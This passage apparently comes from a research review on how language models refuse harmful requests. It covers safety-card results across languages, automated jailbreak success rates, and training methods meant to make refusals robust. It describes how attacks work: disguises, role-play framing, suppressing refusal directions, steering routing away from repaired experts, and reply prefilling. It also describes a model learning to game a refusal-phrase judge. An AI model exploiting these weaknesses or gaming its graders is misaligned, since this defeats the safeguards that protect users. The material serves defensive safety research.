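Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety filters. This reflects what someone misusing the models would face. However, the scores can't be used to compare how well the models themselves refuse, because a developer's filter may cause some of a commercial model's refusals.

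#### Results by language

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gives separate results for seven languages. The table converts its safe-reply rates into failure rates.

| Language | Harmful requests without a safe reply | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% |
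| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% |

English has the highest rate of unsafe replies, the opposite of the usual pattern in small open models. Arabic has the lowest, but also the most over-refusal, at about three times the English rate. The languages rank in nearly opposite order on these two measures, which suggests that the model is slightly more cautious in some languages about both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic sees a difference in caution only for the harmless ones. The differences are small and the card gives no error bars for individual languages, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

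The harder tests, in which the harmful requests were less explicit and the harmless ones more elaborate, were all in English, so they can't reveal a weakness that appears only when unusual wording is combined with another language.

Anthropic's later cards combine the same seven languages into one rate, which can't rule out a weakness in one of them. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave safe replies to 94.67% of harmful requests. If each language had the same number of requests, the remaining 5.33% could be spread evenly across all seven, or one language could have a failure rate of 37% and the other six none. The card gives no evidence of such an extreme split. Anthropic attributes most of the difference from its previous model to requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 sometimes refused and then gave related practical details.

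The same model gave safe replies to 99.53% of the requests when it was run with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app. Developers who build on the model without similar instructions therefore give their users less protection, even when the requests are identical.

#### Results under attack

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a worst-case measure. An automated attacker gets n attempts, adjusting its approach to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding because even rare failures add up over many attempts. GPT-6 Astra did better on this measure than earlier OpenAI models. It was tested without the filters that protect it in normal use, and against attackers that were not used in its training.

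Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, gives the chance that an attack succeeds on a single attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. These figures let readers compare the models under the same test, but they don't show how much the risk grows when an attacker keeps trying.

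Such differences in method make it hard to combine results. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single broad protocol that evaluators apply consistently to leading models. They treat a system card as good evidence of what a developer tested, but not as independent evidence that the developer's model is safer than another. They recommend that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance.

### How far do findings from small open models carry over?

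Small models can differ greatly in safety between well-resourced languages, but the best commercial models don't seem to. Llama-3.1-8B complied about 15 times as often in Korean as in English, whereas Opus 4.6 gave fewer unsafe replies in Korean than in English. The two tests used different requests and scoring, but that is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

Anthropic's seven languages don't include a low-resource language comparable to Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's 23-point gap between English and Yoruba shows that a commercial model can be less safe in such a language, but that model is old and small. More recently, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) concluded that the safety of leading models still depended on the language, whether the input was text or images, and how the models were evaluated. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several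 leading models had good safety ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when users deliberately tried to get around its safeguards.

Refusals also still depend on how a request is framed. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Anthropic's reviewers found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than a comparable earlier model to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate.

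These failures resemble those in small models, but similar behaviour doesn't prove the mechanism is the same. In open models, role-play left the harm signal mostly intact at the request but weakened it near the start of the reply. Developers could measure this signal in their commercial models to see whether it weakens at the same point.

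## Can models be trained to refuse consistently?

Each repair described so far strengthens one weak point, such as the refusal components, the harm signal in some languages, the default persona or the end of the chain of thought. More general methods train a model to reach the same decision on every version of a request, or to keep refusing when one internal route fails.

### Tying open answers to checkable ones

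To train a model to make the same decision on every version of a request, developers need a reliable way to grade its responses. A program can check a multiple-choice answer exactly, but a free-form reply needs a judge model, and the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* proposes Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), which relies more on the program's grades.

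The simplest way to make a model consistent is to penalise any difference between versions. Let R_a be the model's loss (its average reward with the sign reversed) on a checkable version, called the anchor, and let R_o be its loss on an open-ended version. The objective to minimise is then

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For illustration, suppose the losses are error rates of 10% on the anchor and 50% on the open version, and λ is 10. The objective is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. If the anchor's error rate rises to 30% and the open version stays the same, the objective falls to 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. Training would count this as progress, although the model has only become worse. The researchers prove that the objective can reward such a change whenever λ is greater than 1/(R_o − R_a), which is 2.5 here, as long as training can change the two losses separately.

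AIR uses this penalty instead:

(R_o − sg[R_a])²

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which uses the current value of R_a but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of the penalty is therefore 2(R_o − R_a)∇R_o, which contains no term that would make the anchor worse. The anchor's loss can still change, because both versions share the same weights and the ordinary reward applies to both.

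In practice, AIR adds an extra term J to the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

total loss = usual loss + λJ, with J = −average of (R_o − R_a) × r × log p

Here r is the reward for an open-ended reply and p is the probability that the model gave that reply. This term makes well-rewarded replies more likely when the open version scores below the anchor, but its sign flips when the open version scores higher, making the same replies less likely. That helps if the judge scored the open-ended replies too high, but it would also penalize a model that really does better on open requests.

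The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. For safety, they took harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and paired checkable versions with open-ended ones in common disguises. The model generated three replies to each prompt at every step. The table gives the safety results for "familiar" versions and for "new" ones, which the researchers created with different models and procedures.

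| Training | Familiar versions, prompts correct | Familiar, requests correct in every version | New versions, prompts correct | New, requests correct in every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 96.9% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| With the symmetric penalty | 82.2% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| With AIR | 98.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 60.8% |

The symmetric penalty made the model worse on every measure, as the theory predicts. It did much less damage in mathematics, where a program can check most versions. AIR helped most on new versions, but for 39% of requests the model still made a wrong decision on at least one version.

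In a harder test, the researchers replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded open replies for containing stock refusal phrases. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earned almost the maximum reward but scored badly with a stricter judge. With AIR, it also earned the reward but remained much safer, because the anchors still provided a reliable signal.

The evaluation doesn't test for over-refusal. The mathematics and moral questions would penalise a model that refused everything, but not one that refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The anchors also test whether a model chooses the safe option, which is slightly different from writing a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction to answer with a letter weakened the refusal signal, so the two may depend on different routes. AIR ties only the scores together. It brought the activations for different versions of a request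 about 17% closer to their average, but this doesn't show that the versions now share a route to refusal.

### Learning from the model's own refusals

If a model already refuses the plain version of a request, developers can use that refusal to train it to refuse other versions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this at Google DeepMind on four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older commercial model.

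Output training records the model's reply to the plain request, then fine-tunes the model to give the same reply to a disguised version. Activation training compares the residual stream in the two cases:

loss = average of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

The average covers all layers and the tokens that both versions share at the end of the prompt. The researchers compute h₀ with the original weights and keep it fixed, so training can't close the gap by changing how the model processes the plain request. They first tried to match all token positions, but this made training unstable.

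Both methods used only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in disguise, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Without this filter, training could make a model consistently unsafe, because it would also copy the model's mistakes on plain requests.

Output training cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, one of two benchmarks of harmful requests. The table shows the average success rate over both benchmarks and how often Gemini answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

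| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output training prevented far more attacks but caused more over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues attribute the over-refusal partly to how they chose the final models, since some other settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal. They also left out the harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that developers normally add to such training. The over-refusal figures come from only 191 prompts, and their confidence intervals overlap.

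The two methods also have different effects on the model's internals. In a related experiment on sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B, output training made the replies to two versions of a prompt more alike but their activations more different. A model can therefore learn to make the same decision by different routes. This is enough for path-invariant alignment, which concerns decisions, but consistent behaviour in a test is weak evidence that the model handles both versions by the same mechanism.

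Irpan and colleagues changed only the attention weights, not the MLP blocks. If late MLP blocks write most of the refusal signal, as Weng and colleagues found in open chat models, those blocks may already have worked, and training may have mainly changed the information that reached them. But attention blocks can also promote refusal words directly, so the result doesn't show which stage the training repaired.

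### Building backup routes

A model that decides consistently can still depend on a single internal signal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that current models fail open, meaning they comply when part of the refusal mechanism stops working. They removed one refusal direction from each of four chat models, as in the original ablation experiments, and the share of harmful requests answered rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. The other refusal directions in such models therefore don't act as backups.

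Attacks seem to exploit the same weakness. All six published attacks that Coalson and Hong tested weakened activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. In one version of Gemma 2 9B, an attack that succeeded in about 80% of cases never succeeded once they restored the direction. Adding a random vector of the same size instead made no difference. This attack, at least, worked by suppressing the direction.

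#### The training procedure

Their remedy is to make the model learn to refuse without the directions it already uses. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the search method of Wollschläger and colleagues, and add it to the list of directions found so far.
2. Remove every direction on the list from the residual stream, at all layers and token positions, whenever the model processes a harmful training request.
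3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway.

The next round starts with the retrained model, and Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds. To remove several directions at once, they build a matrix Q whose columns have length 1, are at right angles to one another and cover the same space as the directions on the list. The projection is then

h′ = h − QQᵀh

This is the same as ordinary ablation when there is only one direction, but with several it also removes every combination of them, so the model can't refuse by using a mixture of old directions.

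The first of the two losses rewards refusal while the directions are missing:

L_refuse = −Σ log p(yₜ | request, earlier tokens, directions removed)

where the tokens yₜ make up a refusal that the original model wrote. The second loss applies to harmless requests, with no directions removed:

L_harmless = Σ KL(p_original ‖ p_trained)

The second loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's, so the model can't minimise the first loss by refusing everything. The training objective adds the two losses with equal weight. The data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

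#### Results

Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. Training lowered the average success rate of six attacks across these models from 28.4% to 1.6%. With four other training methods, the average was between 2.1% and 11.1%, though the difference from the best of them was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Despite the low overall average, one attack still succeeded against Gemma 2 9B in 21.5% of cases.

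The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 95.4% for the originals. These figures give equal weight to ordinary instructions and to XSTest requests that resemble harmful ones. Compliance with ordinary instructions fell by less than one percentage point, but compliance with the lookalikes fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The test used 50 lookalikes per model. The training data included 200 lookalikes from the same benchmark, so over-refusal may be higher on unfamiliar ones.

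### Are the routes independent?

Coalson and Hong describe the result as multiple independent routes to refusal. Their training procedure checks only that the directions are linearly independent, which is a very weak condition. It accepts a new unit-length direction if the part outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001, so two directions only 0.001 degrees apart would pass. As with the cones of refusal directions, even directions at right angles to each other would not establish separate mechanisms.

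Coalson and Hong's causal tests are more informative. They added each of the ten directions to a model's activations on harmless requests to see whether it could cause refusal on its own. In Llama 3 8B, five of the ten made the model refuse more than 20% of the requests, and three made it refuse more than 90%. In two Gemma models, only two directions caused refusal rates above 90%. But as in the study by Joad and colleagues, many directions can cause refusal when steering is strong enough, so these results don't show that the models normally use them.

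The researchers then removed the ten directions from Llama 3 8B one after another, without restoring any. With all ten removed, the model still answered only 1% of harmful requests. A model trained with only the newest direction removed in each round answered 97% in the same test. The low rate therefore depends on also removing the earlier directions during training.

This test shows that the model can refuse without any of the ten directions. It doesn't show that each direction is a working backup, because whatever keeps the model refusing at the end could also have done so at every earlier step. The test also closely resembles the training, which taught the model to refuse with these directions missing.

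A better check is to look for new directions in the finished model. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered when Coalson and Hong ablated one direction, which they computed separately for each model.

| Model | Original, difference in means | Original, search method | Trained, difference in means | Trained, search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
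| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is the strongest evidence for redundancy, since training could not have targeted these directions. Refusal in Llama 3 8B still partly depends on one direction, but far less than before. Disabling individual neurons also became less effective. To make the trained models comply with most harmful requests, Coalson and Hong had to disable so many neurons that general abilities suffered much more than in the original models.

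It's less clear that the routes fail independently. In Llama 3 8B, only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. The attacks reported in detail weakened all five at once, by 10% to 58%, as would happen if the directions shared an earlier source such as harm recognition. Coalson and Hong emphasise that none of these attacks suppressed every direction completely, which may be why the model kept refusing.

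Three of the six attacks adapted to each trained model, which makes the low success rate more convincing. However, none was designed to suppress several refusal directions at once. Attacks that control how a reply begins still succeeded against the trained Llama 3 8B more than 80% of the time, so backup routes don't necessarily help once a reply has started to comply.

Coalson and Hong tested personas only through role-play in some of the attacks, and they did not compare languages. They did test encoded text and text with missing letters, but the original models complied with only 1.3% of those requests, which left little to improve. They did not test reasoning models, in which the chain of thought can carry or reverse a decision. An experiment in Yoruba would be particularly useful because, if all the routes depend on the same weak harm signal, the trained model should fail there as the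 original does.

### Repairing experts before fixing the router

In a mixture-of-experts model, training can hide an unsafe route without repairing it. Suppose a disguised request normally goes to an expert that helps answer it. Safety training could change that expert, or it could teach the router to send the request to an expert that already supports refusal. Both changes lower the training loss, but the second leaves the first expert as unsafe as before, and a request with a new disguise could reach it. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the second change an alignment shortcut.

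They found evidence for it in OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the model gave safe replies to 99–100% of disguised harmful requests. When they forced it to use the original model's choice of experts while reading the prompt, the rate fell to 54–61%. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from the change in routing. Fine-tuning must also have made some repair, because the original model gave safe replies to only 10–47% of the same requests.

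Their method, RASA, prevents the shortcut by training the experts and the router separately. It first pairs a harmful request that the model refuses with a disguised version that it answers, and gives each expert e a score:

Δₑ = P(e active | disguised, answered) − P(e active | plain, refused)

The experts with the highest scores are the ones that disguised requests use most disproportionately. With the router frozen, RASA trains about 10–15% of the experts in each layer to support refusal. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to minimise

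average over layers of KL(p_plain ‖ p_disguised)

where each p describes how the router distributes that version of the requests among the experts. As in AIR, a stop-gradient keeps the plain version fixed as the target. The two phases alternate for three rounds.

Liang and colleagues repeated the routing test on the repaired OLMoE, and safe replies fell only from 100% to 94–96%. Transplanting just the repaired experts into the original model raised its safe replies from 10% to 74%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the new router. They also report that restoring the selected experts' original weights lowered safe replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts lowered them only to 92%. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because RASA never changes most of the other experts, so restoring random ones changes little.

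The selected experts may not be unsafe in themselves. The score controls for topic because both versions of a request have the same harmful aim, but it could still pick out experts that respond to the format of a disguise. Their position supports this possibility, since 86–96% of the experts that RASA selected during training in OLMoE were in the first four layers, where a model is still processing much of the surface form of its input.

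Protection also depended on which disguises the training included. When Liang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on one of three disguises, it replied safely to every request with that disguise but to only 0–50% of requests with the other two. After training on all three, it replied safely to every request with any of them. In OLMoE, the protection extended to new harmful requests in the same disguises, with safe replies in 87–99% of cases. These results are good evidence that the protection generalises to new requests, but much weaker evidence that it generalises to new disguises.

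In a further test, an attack that tried to steer requests away from the repaired experts succeeded in 12% of cases against RASA, compared with 60% against ordinary fine-tuning. When an adaptive attacker let the harmful aim emerge over several turns of conversation, even an extended version of RASA gave safe replies only 45–55% of the time.

RASA also increased over-refusal in Qwen, which refused 24% of harmless lookalikes after training on all three disguises, up from 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning led to much higher rates of 50–97%.

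### Suppressing the route to a harmful answer

The methods above strengthen the route to refusal. In *TraceRouter*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) instead try to block the route that carries harmful content towards an answer. They leave the weights unchanged and edit the activations as the model runs.

The method first finds the layer at which attention between sensitive words and the things they describe reaches its first peak. A sparse autoencoder then identifies features at that layer that are more active on sensitive prompts than on matched harmless ones, and traces them back to individual neurons. To see where the signal goes next, the researchers set those neurons to zero and give each later neuron a score:

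influence = how often it is active × its average activation when active × its change after the intervention

The neurons with high scores form the harmful path. While the model runs, the method scales their activations and leaves the others alone:

h′ = (1 − λ)h_path + h_rest

With λ = 1, this edit turns the path off. Shi and colleagues describe their method as cutting the path, but the best setting in their image-generation experiments was λ = 2, which does more than cut the path because it reverses the sign of the path's activations.

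The share of attacks that failed, averaged over five kinds of attack, rose from 63.2% to 99.6% in Llama 3 8B and from 6.6% to 98.8% in Mistral-7B. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point. Editing the whole path worked better than editing only the neurons where it starts.

It is less clear why this should make a language model refuse. Features that respond to sensitive content may carry information the model needs for a harmful answer, but they may also help it recognize harm and refuse, in which case suppressing them could make refusal less likely. Shi and colleagues give examples of clear refusals, so this doesn't seem to be the main effect, but they don't show which kind of information the path carries in a language model.

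*TraceRouter*'s most useful controls come from image generators, where strengthening the path made unsafe images more common and suppressing random paths of similar strength did not make the model safer. The researchers did not repeat either control in language models, and their general knowledge test doesn't measure over-refusal. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, they acknowledge that the results need broader replication.

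### How the methods compare

The success rates of these methods can't be ranked directly, because the studies used different models, attacks and judges. The table compares what each method keeps the same, what it requires and how it was tested.

| Method | What it holds constant | What it requires | Variations in the safety tests | Effect on harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | The score across checkable and open versions | Reinforcement learning with several replies to each version | Multiple-choice and other checkable formats, disguises | Not measured |
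| Output training | The reply | One pass of fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples | Familiar and new disguises | 75.5% answered by Gemini |
| Activation training | The residual stream at shared final tokens | The same, plus access to activations | Familiar and new disguises | 88.3% answered by Gemini |
| Fail-closed training | Refusal when known directions are missing | Ten rounds, with about twice the usual computation per update | Six attacks, three of them adaptive, and garbled text | Compliance down from 92.4% to 79.6% on average |
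| RASA | The choice of experts | A search for experts, then three short rounds of training | Three disguises, an adaptive attack and longer conversations | Refusals up from 5% to 24% in Qwen |
| TraceRouter | Nothing directly; it suppresses one path | A sparse autoencoder and tracing for each new model | Five kinds of attack | Not measured |

Output training is the easiest to adopt because it needs only prompts and replies. There is better evidence that fail-closed training produces redundancy, but it requires access to the model's internals and many more training steps. The two could be combined, with output training making decisions more consistent and fail-closed training making them less dependent on a single signal.

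The main safety tests of all these methods disguise or reformat requests but don't translate them. Output training could be extended to other languages by teaching a model to answer a request in Yoruba, for example, with a translation of its refusal to the same request in English. Activation training would probably need little adaptation, because it compares only the tokens that two prompts share at the end. For a request and its translation, these would mostly be formatting tokens, where many studies measure the refusal signal.

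Translating requests would also reveal a limit that disguising them in English can hide. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B could barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless lookalikes in Amharic, so a model trained only to refuse the harmful ones might learn to refuse both. Adding lookalikes to the training data would help only if the model also learned to tell them apart from harmful requests.
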